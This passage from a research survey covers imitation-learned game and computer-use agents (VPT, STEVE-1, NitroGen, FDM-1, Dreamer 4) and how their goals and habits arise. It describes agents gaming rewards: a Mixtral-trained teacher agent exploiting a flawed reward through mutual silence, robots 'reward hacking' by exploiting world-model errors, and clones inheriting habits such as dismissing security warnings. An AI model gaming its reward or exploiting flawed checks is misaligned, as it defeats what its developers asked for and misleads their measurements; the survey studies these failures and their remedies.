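2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them common if they bring more reward.
3. A policy that nearly maximizes reward can have a short description, such as "search for the actions with the highest reward."
4. Because the imitator favors short programs, it is especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior like this.

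More data doesn't solve the problem. Any explanation of how people play Minecraft can be extended with a rule that the player will start maximizing some reward after first seeing an event that has never occurred in the recordings. Both versions predict the same behavior up to that event, so the recordings can't distinguish them. The extended version is less probable only because its program is longer.

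If the extra rule takes 30 bits to write, the imitator gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a billion. That sounds negligible, but an agent can switch to maximizing reward for a total KL cost of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats. It pays this once, however long it then behaves in the new way. In general, for some policy $\pi$ that achieves nearly the highest possible reward after the event,

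$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \lesssim K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(x)) + d \ \text{ bits}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the imitator, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies the reward $U$, the unprecedented event $E$, or the product $v\,\xi(x)$, where $v$ is the value that the policy must exceed and $\xi(x)$ is the imitator's probability for the history so far. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search. The amount of training data doesn't appear in this bound. With more data, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, so the next one takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

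The researchers also tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model. One copy played a student, and they trained an agent to play the teacher, rewarding it more when the student's replies sounded more positive. Another copy of Mixtral served as the reference policy. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation instead of a penalty.

The agent learned to say nothing. When the student also said nothing, the empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the agent could start mutual silence at the beginning of the conversation and continue it using few additional nats. It also used fewer blank lines to fit in more rewarded replies. With 10 nats, it managed this less reliably. Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

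A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough for the agent to normally do something that Mixtral would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so the agent probably moved further from human behavior than its distance from Mixtral suggests. Longer conversations didn't make silence less common, even though they spread the same budget over more words.

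The result supports the idea that an agent can exploit simple behavior with little KL divergence from an imitator, provided the imitator still gives that behavior some probability. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing policies are generally simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator. The reward was plainly flawed, but developers would need the KL limit to work when the reward is flawed.

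### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference policy with a more cautious imitator, described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it requests help from the demonstrator.

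For example, three explanations of a Minecraft player might give chopping a tree probabilities of 1, 0.99 and 0.8, and breaking a neighbor's block probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.2. The cautious imitator would chop with probability 0.8, ask for help with probability 0.2, and never break the block. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore also within that budget of the demonstrator. Requests for help also become rare over time.

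Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it with a real model. It would also be difficult to use with web video, because the people in old recordings can't answer questions. And it only rules out actions the demonstrators would never take, so it would not rule out breaking a neighbor's blocks, which some players in a large collection of Minecraft footage do.

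Readers of Cohen and colleagues' online summary disagreed about how much a KL limit would hold agents back. One argued that rewards can generalize further than behavior, since we might want an agent to cure malaria through steps no person would have taken. Another thought that if past rewards are a good guide in a new situation, past behavior probably is too.

### Redirecting a clone without a reward

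In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) changed VPT's behavior without giving it a reward. They trained it to follow instructions by relabeling recorded play with the outcome it reached. If a player wandered around and then dug up some dirt, the recording became an example of how to reach that scene, whatever the player had intended.

Researchers picked random moments in recordings of play and used another model, MineCLIP, to turn the 16 frames leading up to each moment into a vector. During training, VPT received this vector as its goal and learned to predict the actions that led to that moment. A separate model converted written instructions into the same kind of vector. The training used about a month of play, some of it by people and some by VPT's own agents, and cost $60 in computing. Every recording reaches some outcome, so VPT could learn without waiting for a rare reward.

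With suitable instructions, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as the early-game clone. It also followed instructions much better than Baker and colleagues' caption-steered version of VPT, and reliably completed 12 of 13 test tasks.

The clone's old habits were still there, though. STEVE-1 often ignored its goal and played as VPT normally would. Lifshitz and colleagues countered this by comparing its predictions with and without the goal, and exaggerating the difference:

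$$\text{scores} = (1 + \lambda)\, f(\text{with goal}) - \lambda\, f(\text{without goal}).$$

The scores $f$ determine the probability of each action. Suppose STEVE-1 would dig 40% of the time without a goal and 50% of the time when told to get dirt, and would chop trees the rest of the time. With $\lambda = 5$, it would dig about 88% of the time when told to get dirt. In tests, choosing a good value of $\lambda$ increased the amount of dirt collected by a factor of 7.5 and the amount of wood by a factor of 15.

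STEVE-1 was much worse at tasks that required preparation. When told directly to make planks or build a tower, it almost always failed. When told to collect logs first and then make planks, it succeeded 70% of the time, and when told to collect dirt first and then build a tower, it succeeded half the time. STEVE-1 therefore had the skills for each step but usually didn't work out that it needed the materials first. We would expect an agent that pursued the outcome by whatever means were available to work that out.

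Lifshitz and colleagues also compared four starting points: an untrained network, the original clone, the early-game clone, and an agent that Baker and colleagues had trained toward the diamond pickaxe from the original clone. The pickaxe agent generally did best after retraining, probably because it had already practiced so much. If its earlier rewards had given it a goal that resisted change, it would probably have been harder to redirect than the clones.

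## NitroGen and FDM-1: whose behavior enters the training data

When STEVE-1 ignored its instructions, it reverted to behavior from VPT, which had learned largely from people in Minecraft videos. The people in the training videos can therefore influence an agent even after developers retrain it. Two systems from 2026 extended cloning beyond Minecraft. NitroGen plays video games with a controller and learned from footage of more than 1,000 games. FDM-1 operates a computer with a mouse and keyboard and learned from screen recordings. Their developers found and labeled demonstrations in different ways, which affects what each model copies.

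### Reading the buttons off the screen

Some players add an input overlay to their videos, usually a small picture of a gamepad in the corner whose buttons light up as the player presses them. Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of these videos for NitroGen. VPT's inverse dynamics model had to infer each keypress from its effects in the game, but the NitroGen researchers could read each action directly from the overlay.

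Their software compares 25 frames from each video with about 300 images of common controllers, then cuts out the part of the screen that matches best. A neural network takes this cutout from pairs of consecutive frames and outputs which buttons are down and where each joystick is on an 11-by-11 grid. To train the network, the researchers generated 8 million frames with known answers by drawing controllers with random button presses over game footage. They varied the controllers' size and transparency and the video compression, because these differ in real videos. On recordings of six games with logged inputs, the network identified button presses with 96% accuracy and explained 84% of the variance in joystick positions.

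The researchers then kept only the stretches of video in which the player was using the controls at least half the time, because training on everything had made the model do nothing too often, as had happened with VPT. This left about 55% of the footage, or 40,000 hours. They also covered the gamepad picture in the training frames. Otherwise NitroGen could have learned to read the buttons from the picture, a form of causal confusion that would have left it unable to play a game without one.

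### Who displays their controller

The 71,000 hours came from 818 creators, an average of about 87 hours each. Input overlays first became popular among speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible. Magne and colleagues note that many other players, including casual ones, now use them. They searched for a mix of games and skill levels but don't report how much of the footage is speedrunning. People who show their button presses probably still care more about technique than most players do.

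A speedrunner may run past enemies, ignore treasure and skip every conversation to finish the game quickly. An agent trained to imitate the speedrunner could learn to skip conversations without learning the goal of finishing quickly. It would then keep skipping them even when a conversation contained something it needed.

The choice of overlay also favors certain games. Action role-playing games make up 34.9% of the final dataset and platform games 18.4%, while strategy games and others that people play with a keyboard are less common. Fifteen games have over 1,000 hours each, so together they account for more than a third of the total. If a few creators supplied most of the footage for one of these games, NitroGen would play it mostly in their style.

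The activity filter makes the sample more lopsided by favoring constant fighting and running. Players press few buttons while they read, watch a guard's route or decide what to do next, so the filter is most likely to remove these moments. It solved a real problem, but it may also have removed many examples that show when a careful player waits.

### What NitroGen can pursue with one frame

NitroGen takes a single frame as input and produces the next 16 actions. It has no memory of earlier frames and doesn't receive its previous actions, so it can't repeat them as a copycat policy would. But it also has no record of having searched a room, or of needing a key for a door that appeared a minute ago. It could keep bringing about an outcome only if each frame contained enough information to continue, such as a visible enemy or a marker pointing to the next destination.

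Magne and colleagues found no benefit from giving NitroGen more frames. They suggest that the current screen is usually enough in action games. The result may be partly due to their choice of tasks, since the opening screen made it clear enough what to do. They acknowledge that NitroGen can't plan far ahead or follow instructions.

Without any further training, NitroGen completed a fair share of 30 tasks in ten games. It did about as well in games with randomly generated levels as in games with fixed ones, so it hadn't just memorized routes. To test how well its skills carried over to a new game, the researchers trained a model on every game except one, fine-tuned it on that game, and compared it with a model trained only on that game, using the same amount of data and computing power. In a 3D action role-playing game, with 30 hours of new footage, the pretrained model's success rate was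 higher in relative terms by 52% on combat tasks, 25% on navigation, and only 5% on tasks involving mechanics specific to that game.

So the model mostly carried over what many games have in common. This is good evidence of transferable skills, but it doesn't show whether any preferences transferred too, since a policy that attacks every character it meets would also do well at combat tasks. Researchers could test this by adding peaceful characters and checking whether NitroGen leaves them alone when attacking would be easy.

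### Labeling 11 million hours of computer use

Most screen recordings don't show the keyboard, so Standard Intelligence, the developer of FDM-1, used inverse dynamics, as VPT had. The company's report, *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, describes an archive of 11 million hours. It gives film editing, coding livestreams and video game playthroughs as examples of the video available online. The company trained an IDM on 40,000 hours of contractor recordings, about 20 times as much as VPT's IDM had, and used it to label the archive. FDM-1 then learned from part of the labeled archive.

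Many computer actions are easy to infer. If a K appears in a document, the person probably pressed the K key. Copying is harder to infer because the copy shortcut usually changes nothing on screen. If a sentence that was on screen reappears somewhere else a minute later, the person must have copied it, and we can tell roughly when. The IDM therefore needs to see minutes of video before and after an action, rather than a few seconds as in VPT.

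The labels in a recording also depend on one another. A word that appears in a document may have come from typing or from pasting, and a labeler that decided on each keypress separately could combine parts of both answers. Standard Intelligence found that typos were extremely common with a simpler training method, and one of the developers explained on Hacker News, a discussion site, that several different labels can be correct for the same video. They solved this with masked diffusion:

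1. The IDM receives all the frames in a clip, with a blank after each one where the actions belong.
2. It estimates the probabilities of the possible actions for every blank.
3. It fills in only the blanks it is most confident about.
4. It estimates the rest again, now using the actions it has already filled in, and repeats until none are left.

The obvious paste can therefore help it find the invisible copy.

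FDM-1 itself learned by behavioral cloning, with both the frames and its earlier actions as input. It outputs key presses and releases, scrolling, and mouse movements. Each mouse movement combines one of 49 horizontal sizes with one of 49 vertical sizes, and the sizes are more finely spaced for small movements. The model was also trained to predict where the next click would land, which makes the cursor's path more accurate.

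Unlike most computer-use agents, FDM-1 didn't start from a model already trained on a huge amount of text and images, although its training included transcripts of speech in the videos. Any bad habits it has therefore most likely come from the recordings. Its memory is also far longer than NitroGen's. A video encoder compresses about an hour and 40 minutes of video, at 30 frames per second, into a million tokens (the units the model processes). FDM-1 could in principle keep pursuing a goal from an hour earlier, though the published tests don't establish whether it does.

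### Better with the mouse, slower at typing

Standard Intelligence compared models trained on the IDM's labels with models trained on the contractors' real inputs, using 5,000 attempts per task at each stage of training. The models trained on IDM labels did better at hitting targets with the mouse, remembering symbols and operating on-screen controls. At typing and understanding words, they kept improving, but more slowly than the models trained on contractor data. The company attributes the slower improvement to errors in the IDM's labels.

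That explanation is plausible. The cursor is visible in nearly every frame, so its movements are easy to recover. Typing is harder to recover because a password field shows only dots and autocomplete produces letters nobody typed. But the two datasets contained different people doing different things, and training on the contractor data stopped early because the data had started to repeat. So the advantage with the mouse may come from more varied footage rather than good labels. A cleaner test would train one model on the contractors' real inputs and another on the IDM's labels for the same recordings.

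Whose behavior is included may matter most for tasks that few people record. One of FDM-1's developers wrote on Hacker News that the archive has many tutorials for complicated design programs but fewer recordings of people idly browsing. People who make tutorials know what they will do next and often cut their mistakes. They also rarely publish recordings of themselves reading private email or deciding whether to trust an attachment.

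FDM-1's driving demonstration is an odd example of inherited behavior. A developer drove a car around San Francisco for about 45 minutes using arrow keys, and FDM-1 trained on the recording. It learned to predict the driver's keypresses better than a model that had the same video encoder but no training on internet recordings. The developer credited this to video games in the archive. If that is right, people playing video games taught FDM-1 something about steering a real car. They could also have taught it to cut corners, since a crash in a game has few consequences, but a test of steering accuracy wouldn't reveal where such a habit came from.

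### How selection, filtering and labeling change a habit

A clone can inherit a distorted picture of human behavior because of who made the recordings, which clips the developers kept, or how the labeler misread them. Suppose that people in a certain situation belong to several groups. Group $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the recordings and takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_i(a)$. The filter keeps clips of that action with probability $k(a)$, and the labeler reports action $a$ as $a'$ with probability $C(a' \mid a)$. With unlimited data, the clone learns

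$$\hat\pi(a') = \frac{\sum_a C(a' \mid a)\, k(a) \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(a)}{\sum_a k(a) \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(a)}.$$

For example, suppose a security warning has two buttons, "continue" and "cancel". Tutorial makers click "continue" 90% of the time because they have rehearsed, and everyone else clicks it 40% of the time. Tutorial makers are 5% of the people who see the warning but appear in 80% of the recordings of it. People who cancel tend to stop and read first, so an activity filter discards half of their clips. The labeler then mislabels a quarter of the remaining cancellations as "continue", since the warning disappears either way.

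| Stage | Share who "continue" |
|---|---|
| Everyone who sees the warning | 42.5% |
| People in the recordings | 80% |
| Clips that survive the filter | 89% |
| Labels the clone learns from | 92% |

These numbers are invented, and in practice the effects could also cancel out. But more footage of the same kind would not correct any of these effects. The clone would have a strong habit of dismissing warnings, but the habit would serve no goal.

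Unlike the other distortions, labeling errors can teach a clone to do things that no demonstrator did. NitroGen's overlays, for instance, show each button press after a small delay. If a player dodges just in time, the label may fall a frame or two late, and a clone trained on many such labels would tend to dodge late. Players can also assign buttons differently, so the same press may mean "jump" in one video and "attack" in another.

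Computer recordings have similar problems. Another IDM, described in p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, labels only the actions that the frames visually imply. It looks at ten screenshots covering about two seconds, so it would probably miss a copy command if the paste came a minute later. It might also miss someone saving a file, since many programs barely change on screen when they save. A clone trained on such labels could learn to work for an hour without saving, even though the people in the videos saved often. The IDM learned from Mac recordings, and FriendliAI, a company that hosts it, warns that it can confuse the Command and Control keys. Random errors would partly average out, but an IDM that always chose the Mac key when labeling Windows recordings would teach a clone to press the wrong key every time. FDM-1's developers acknowledge that their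 IDM also has trouble with program-specific shortcuts.

Developers can measure some of these effects. They can check what people were doing in the clips their filter discarded. They can also compare an IDM's labels with logged keypresses, as long as the logged recordings resemble the rest of the archive. It is much harder to find out how people who never publish recordings behave.

### Same tutorials, different labels

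*Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on labeling, because it kept the videos the same and changed only the labels. The researchers asked a language model to propose tasks in 69 computer programs, searched for tutorials on them, and removed segments that were blurred, zoomed in or showed only someone talking, which left 53,125 videos. They trained their IDM on about 600,000 actions by an automated web-browsing program, so no human demonstrator influenced how it interpreted the screen.

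On new web pages, the IDM labeled 91.7% of actions correctly, including details such as where the person clicked. Typing was its weakest category, at 86%. An earlier method, TongUI, got 72.3% right overall. It labels videos by asking UI-TARS, an existing computer-use agent, what the person did. Song and colleagues then trained UI-TARS and Qwen 2.5-VL, a general model for images and text, on each set of labels. The table gives the models' success rates on two collections of computer tasks, OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena.

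| Model and test | No training on the videos | TongUI labels | IDM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-VL, OSWorld | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS, OSWorld | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

UI-TARS got worse when trained on TongUI's labels, which were its own predictions of what people had done. The same labels helped Qwen somewhat, perhaps because it was so poor at using computers to begin with. Both models improved with more accurate labels. Good demonstrators are therefore not enough if the labels are poor. However, the IDM's 91.7% accuracy was measured only on web pages, and its accuracy on tutorials for music or design software is unknown. It compares two screenshots at a time, so it would probably label a copy shortcut, which usually leaves the screen unchanged, as waiting.

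Watch and Learn also adds explanations that the demonstrators never gave. When it shows videos to an agent as examples, it uses each video's title as the task and has a language model write a reason for each step. Examples with frames alone left the OSWorld success rate of o3, an OpenAI model, at 21.8%. Adding actions raised it to 23.0%, and adding the written reasons raised it to 24.3%. These reasons are guesses about why someone clicked, much like the instructions that a model wrote for P2P's recordings. An agent could learn to give sensible reasons for a step that the person took out of habit.

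### Learning actions last

Induction Labs released Photon-1 in 2026. Most of its training uses no action labels and so avoids labeling errors. According to gmagazine, the developers started with an index of 2 billion public videos and kept about 2 million screen recordings. After removing redundant frames, they had 18 years of video at one frame per second. Photon-1 learned to predict a compressed version of the next frame, and so had to predict what the person at the computer would do.

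The developers then used fewer than 35,000 recordings with actions to teach Photon-1 to control a computer and follow instructions. It now predicts the next state of the screen, then produces an action to reach it. The two kinds of data may have different effects, as in Morin and colleagues' formula. The 2 million unlabeled recordings could shape what Photon-1 tends to do, while the small labeled set mainly connects those tendencies to the mouse and keyboard. Data selection still matters just as much, and removing redundant frames takes out pauses, as NitroGen's filter does.

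In the last stage of training, Photon-1 practiced on virtual computers and got rewards when a program confirmed that it had completed a task. The computers included a copy of ChatGPT, and Photon-1 learned to use it to draft documents and answer factual questions. The article attributes this to habits it picked up from people in the videos. But the developers had put the chatbot there, and using it may have earned more reward. Some of the 35,000 recordings might also have shown people using one. To separate these explanations, the developers could give the same practice to a model that had never seen the unlabeled videos. If it used the chatbot just as often, the reward would be enough to explain the behavior.

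### Tests of unwanted behavior

The developers of these four systems appear to have published no tests of unwanted behavior. Their results cover task completion, action prediction and software navigation, but not whether the models dismiss warnings, expose private information or attack characters they should leave alone. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Standard Intelligence plans to develop safety guardrails for computer use, and the company's *A Brief Fundraising Update* describes its long-term mission as building aligned artificial general intelligence.

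The company already has much of what it needs to run such tests. It can save the state of a virtual computer, copy it, and run over a million attempts an hour across 80,000 machines. It could show FDM-1 the same security warning thousands of times, changing only whether the file was safe, and give contractors the same choice. If FDM-1 dismissed the warning far more often than the contractors did, the developers could check whether the tutorials, the filter or the labels were responsible.

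## Dreamer 4: a policy trained inside a learned Minecraft

A clone can only learn what the people in its recordings did, however carefully developers select and label them. Dreamer 4 starts as a clone but improves by trial and error inside a neural network's imitation of Minecraft, without ever playing the real game during training. Hafner and colleagues wanted a method that would suit robots, since practice with a half-trained robot is slow and often unsafe. They gave Dreamer 4 the task of finding a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions.

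Dreamer 4 took all its data from the recordings that OpenAI's contractors had made for VPT and used none of VPT's web video. The recordings contain 2,541 hours of play, with logged keypresses and a record of events such as crafting an item.

### Learning the game before the player

The world model has 2 billion parameters. One part compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, and a larger part predicts the numbers for the next frame from earlier frames and actions. To train the larger part, the researchers mixed random noise into the compressed frames and had the network recover the originals. Leaving out a refinement for speed, the loss is

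$$L = \lVert f_\theta(\tilde z, \tau, a) - z \rVert^2, \qquad \tilde z = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau z,$$

where $z$ is the clean video, $\epsilon$ is noise, $a$ is the player's actions and $\tau$ sets how much of each frame survives. When $\tau$ is zero for the newest frame, the network has to work out what comes next from the past and the action alone. The refinement lets it generate a frame in 4 steps instead of 64 or more, so it runs at 21 frames per second on one GPU, about the speed of the real game.

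To test the world model, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall and riding a boat, and managed 14. Only 5 were possible in the best earlier model, partly because it filled in large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's world model draws on only the last 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes blur or change into other items.

The diamond agent had actions for all its footage, but a separate test of video prediction suggests that the world model needs far fewer. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video, with actions for only 100 hours. That gave its predictions 85% of the benefit of full labels by one measure of image accuracy and 100% by another. When the actions came only from Minecraft's ordinary landscapes, the model still achieved 76% and 80% on the same measures in the game's two other dimensions, which it had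 seen only in unlabeled video. This fits Morin and colleagues' finding that the controls are the easy part to learn.

Next, the researchers added outputs that predict the player's actions and rewards for a given task. There were 20 tasks, such as mining a log or opening a furnace. The event record supplied both the task labels and the rewards, with a reward whenever the event occurred. With $h_t$ as the network's summary of recent play and the current task, this part of the loss is

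$$L = -\sum_{n=0}^{8} \ln p_\theta(a_{t+n} \mid h_t) - \sum_{n=0}^{8} \ln p_\theta(r_{t+n} \mid h_t).$$

The first sum is behavioral cloning, extended a few actions ahead. The second trains the reward predictor.

The researchers didn't give the world model the task, because it might otherwise have learned that diamonds appear when the task is to mine diamonds, whatever the player does. They cloned behavior only from clips in which the player completed a task, but trained the world model on unselected clips during this phase, because a model trained only on successes would predict success too often.

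### Practice in imagination

For the reinforcement learning, Hafner and colleagues froze the main network. Each imagined clip began from a moment in a recording. The policy chose an action, the world model generated the next frame, and the reward predictor scored it. Another output estimated the rewards that would come after the clip ended.

The researchers sorted the imagined actions into a set $D^+$, which turned out at least as well as expected, and a set $D^-$, which turned out worse. They then minimized

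$$L = \frac{0.5}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \frac{0.5}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+} \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \frac{0.3}{N}\sum_{s} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{clone}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The first term makes bad actions less likely and the second makes good ones more likely. Only whether the imagined reward is higher or lower than expected matters, so an enormous reward has no more weight than one slightly higher than expected.

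The last term keeps the policy close to the players' behavior by comparing it with a frozen copy of the clone at each of the $N$ imagined moments. This penalty is the reverse of VPT's and is the kind that Cohen and colleagues study. It discourages new kinds of behavior more strongly than VPT's does, though it still doesn't guarantee that the policy acts like a person. It also penalizes the policy only lightly for dropping human habits. Suppose the clone goes left half the time and right half the time, and the new policy always goes left. Dreamer 4's penalty is 0.69 nats before weighting, whereas VPT's would be infinite.

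### Seven diamonds in a thousand games

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds, starting with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of games in which each agent obtained each item. The plain clone learned from the same recordings without first learning to predict video.

| Item | VPT's early-game clone | Plain clone | Clone built on the world model | Dreamer 4 |
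|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The difference between the last two columns shows the effect of imagination training. Seven diamonds against none is a small difference, but the increase in iron pickaxes is much too large to be luck in the test games. Dreamer 4 was also faster, averaging 13.3 minutes to make an iron pickaxe when it succeeded, compared with 17.0 for the clone. Imagination training therefore taught it something that holds in the real game, despite the world model's flaws.

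Task labels made an even bigger difference. In these tests, the researchers gave the agents a fixed list of instructions: mine 10 logs, craft 20 planks, make a crafting table, and so on, up to mining diamonds. VPT's clone had no such list. When Hafner and colleagues removed task labels from the clone built on the world model, it made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of games instead of 16.9%. Much of what looks like persistent pursuit of a diamond therefore came from the list. With 9.6 seconds of memory, the policy would have had trouble keeping track of the plan by itself.

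*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer's previous version, which learned to find diamonds without any recordings. It trained from scratch in the real game, although with simplified crafting controls. Its goals couldn't have come from human players, whereas Dreamer 4's could have come from several sources.

### Where a goal can enter

The recorded players are the first influence on the policy. Their habits shape the clone it starts from, and the KL penalty preserves some of those habits. Imagined games begin from moments in the recordings, so the players also affect which situations the policy practices in. If none of them ever stood in a desert beside a chest of logs, the policy would be unlikely to practice there.

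The task labels add goals that the designers chose, but they record only what a player did, not why. A player who breaks a log to clear a path still produces an example of mining a log. Training on these labels rewards the policy for mining a log even when the log is useless. Lifshitz and colleagues similarly relabeled recordings with their outcomes, but Dreamer 4 then optimizes the outcome.

The reward predictor has to recognize success from video, and it may reward something that merely accompanies success. If the surrounding rock is dark in every recording where a player mines a diamond, the predictor might learn to reward breaking things in dark rock. The policy would then do what its reward favored, so the problem would be a faulty reward, not goal misgeneralization. Dreamer 4's policy and reward predictor also use features from the same network, so something those features miss could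 cause errors in both.

Finally, the world model can mispredict the effects of actions. The policy can then learn to pursue its original goal by means that don't work in the real game, even if it doesn't learn a new goal.

### How a policy exploits a mistake

In the classic example, from *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned version of Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing, and sometimes made fireballs vanish as they formed. In the real game, the monsters fired anyway. The researchers made the trick less reliable by adding randomness to the model's predictions, which pushed the agent to learn to dodge.

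The agent didn't need to know that the world was false. Reinforcement learning favors whatever scores well, and a strategy can score well because it works or because the model is wrong about it. If $V(\pi)$ is the real value of a policy and $e(\pi)$ is the model's error, training maximizes

$$\hat V(\pi) = V(\pi) + e(\pi).$$

The more policies training searches through, the more likely it is to find one whose performance the learned world model greatly overestimates. An error that makes the world seem harsher than it is may hide a good strategy, but training does not push the policy toward such errors.

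For example, an imagined inventory in which items change could occasionally turn something into a log. Suppose that opening and closing the inventory takes four actions and produces a log one time in five. The policy would get a log every 20 actions on average, while chopping one takes 60. It would learn to keep opening and closing its inventory, which would produce no logs in the real game. The KL penalty might not help much, because players open their inventories all the time and the penalty only discourages unusual actions, regardless of whether the predicted result is correct. This example is invented, and Hafner and colleagues report no such behavior. Their success rates come from the real game, so they don't show how much better the policy did in imagination.

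### Robots that succeed only in the video

Robotics researchers have measured that gap. Their policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models first learn by cloning, then practice in generated video.

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained such a policy inside a video model of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that stood in for reality. The policy's success rate in the generated video could keep rising while its success rate in LIBERO lagged. The researchers illustrate the problem with a grasp that works in the video but fails when the robot tries it. They identify two causes. Small errors grow because the model builds each prediction on its earlier ones, and the improving policy starts to act in ways that the model's training data didn't cover.

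A third cause is that most robot recordings show success. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, found that existing video models often showed the robot picking up an object even when its gripper had narrowly missed. A model trained on few near misses is unlikely to predict one. This error is a problem for reinforcement learning because it rewards sloppy grasps as much as good ones.

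In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a real robot arm had to push a cube into a dustpan. After practicing in generated video, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube, which didn't accomplish the task. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute it to the world model's poor modeling of spatial details. The policy's success rate on the real robot still rose, from 8 of 30 attempts to 12. A policy can exploit one error in a simulation while learning useful things from the rest of it, so better overall performance doesn't rule out exploitation.

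### Feeding the policy's experience back

World-VLA-Loop tries to fix the world model where the policy has found it to be wrong. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect about 50 successes and 50 near misses for each task, with the robot's actions.
2. They train a world model on these to predict both the video and whether the attempt succeeded.
3. The policy practices inside the model.
4. The researchers run the improved policy on the real robot and add its successes and failures to the data.
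5. They retrain the world model and repeat the practice, starting again from the original clone.

In three tests, the generated video showed the correct outcome 90% to 92% of the time when the training data included near misses, but only 54% to 66% of the time when the researchers left them out. The table shows how many of 30 real attempts succeeded.

| Task | Original clone | After one round | After two rounds |
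|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 8 | 12 | 16 |

Liu and colleagues also report more precise movements after the second round. The overall improvement is convincing, but the difference between the two rounds is small enough that it could be luck. The second world model also had more data, so the table doesn't show whether getting that data from the updated policy mattered.

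Jiang and colleagues tested this by training three world models. The first used 1,500 recordings of the original policy, the second used 2,500 recordings of that policy, and the third used 1,500 of the original policy and 1,000 of the improved one. Policies that practiced in these models succeeded in 75.8%, 77.5% and 82.5% of attempts, respectively, averaged over two groups of LIBERO tasks. The extra 1,000 recordings helped much more when they came from the improved policy. After the update, success in the video also matched success in LIBERO more closely.

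Another remedy is to give errors less time to grow. Jiang and colleagues started some imagined attempts just before the point where the policy usually failed, such as the moment of grasping, so that the model didn't have to predict everything leading up to it. Without this, the 82.5% fell to 79.7%. The complete method also worked on physical robots, raising one arm's average success rate over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%. An earlier method that also used imagined practice but never updated its world model reached 64.5%.

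Developers can also discount rewards from video that looks unreliable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a model to estimate how far generated clips depart from what would really happen. If it gives a clip a score $H$ between 0 and 1, the policy's reward becomes

$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H) R.$$

Average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks was 63.7%, compared with 48.7% for the clone and 60.9% for a version of WoVR without the world-model update. On a real humanoid robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 27 for the clone and 29 for WoVR. These margins over WoVR are small. The discount is also small. With $\alpha = 0.3$, which worked best on two of the three groups, a completely false success still earns 0.7, while an ordinary failure earns nothing. Training would still favor the false success if the policy couldn't find a real one.

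Companies now train robots this way too. Embo, a startup whose team includes people who worked on Dreamer, says its robot model learns from internet video and then practices "in diverse imagined scenarios" (Embo, 2026).

### A false world or an unintended goal

A policy that exploits errors in the learned world should fail in the real game. The inventory-flicking agent gets no logs there, so it fails even by the standard that training rewarded. A policy with an unintended goal, however, can keep achieving that goal in the real game. For example, an agent that learned to hoard logs when its designers wanted tools could still gather real logs.

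The case of the robot that moved in front of the cube is harder to classify. The generated video may have shown the cube sliding into the dustpan, in which case the policy exploited a false prediction about movement. Or the video may have correctly shown the cube staying put, but the reward predictor counted the attempt as a success. Researchers could tell which happened by running the reward predictor on footage of the real robot as well as on generated video.

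| Problem | Predicted reward in generated video | Predicted reward on real footage | Real task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model predicts the wrong result | High | Low | Low |
| Reward predictor mistakes failure for success | High | High | Low |
| Policy has an unintended goal | High | High | High until the scene changes |

These are the simplest cases, and a single policy can have several of these problems at once. Worn joints or unfamiliar lighting could also cause a low score on the real robot, so researchers would need to compare that score with the original clone's under the same conditions.

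Training the world model on the policy's real attempts corrects a false world, because those attempts expose the model's errors, but it may do nothing about an unintended goal. Suppose the dustpan were always to the right of the cube, and the robot learned to push cubes to the right. Its real attempts would succeed, so the new recordings wouldn't reveal the problem until someone moved the dustpan.

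## WHAM and robot video models: predicting the actor along with the world

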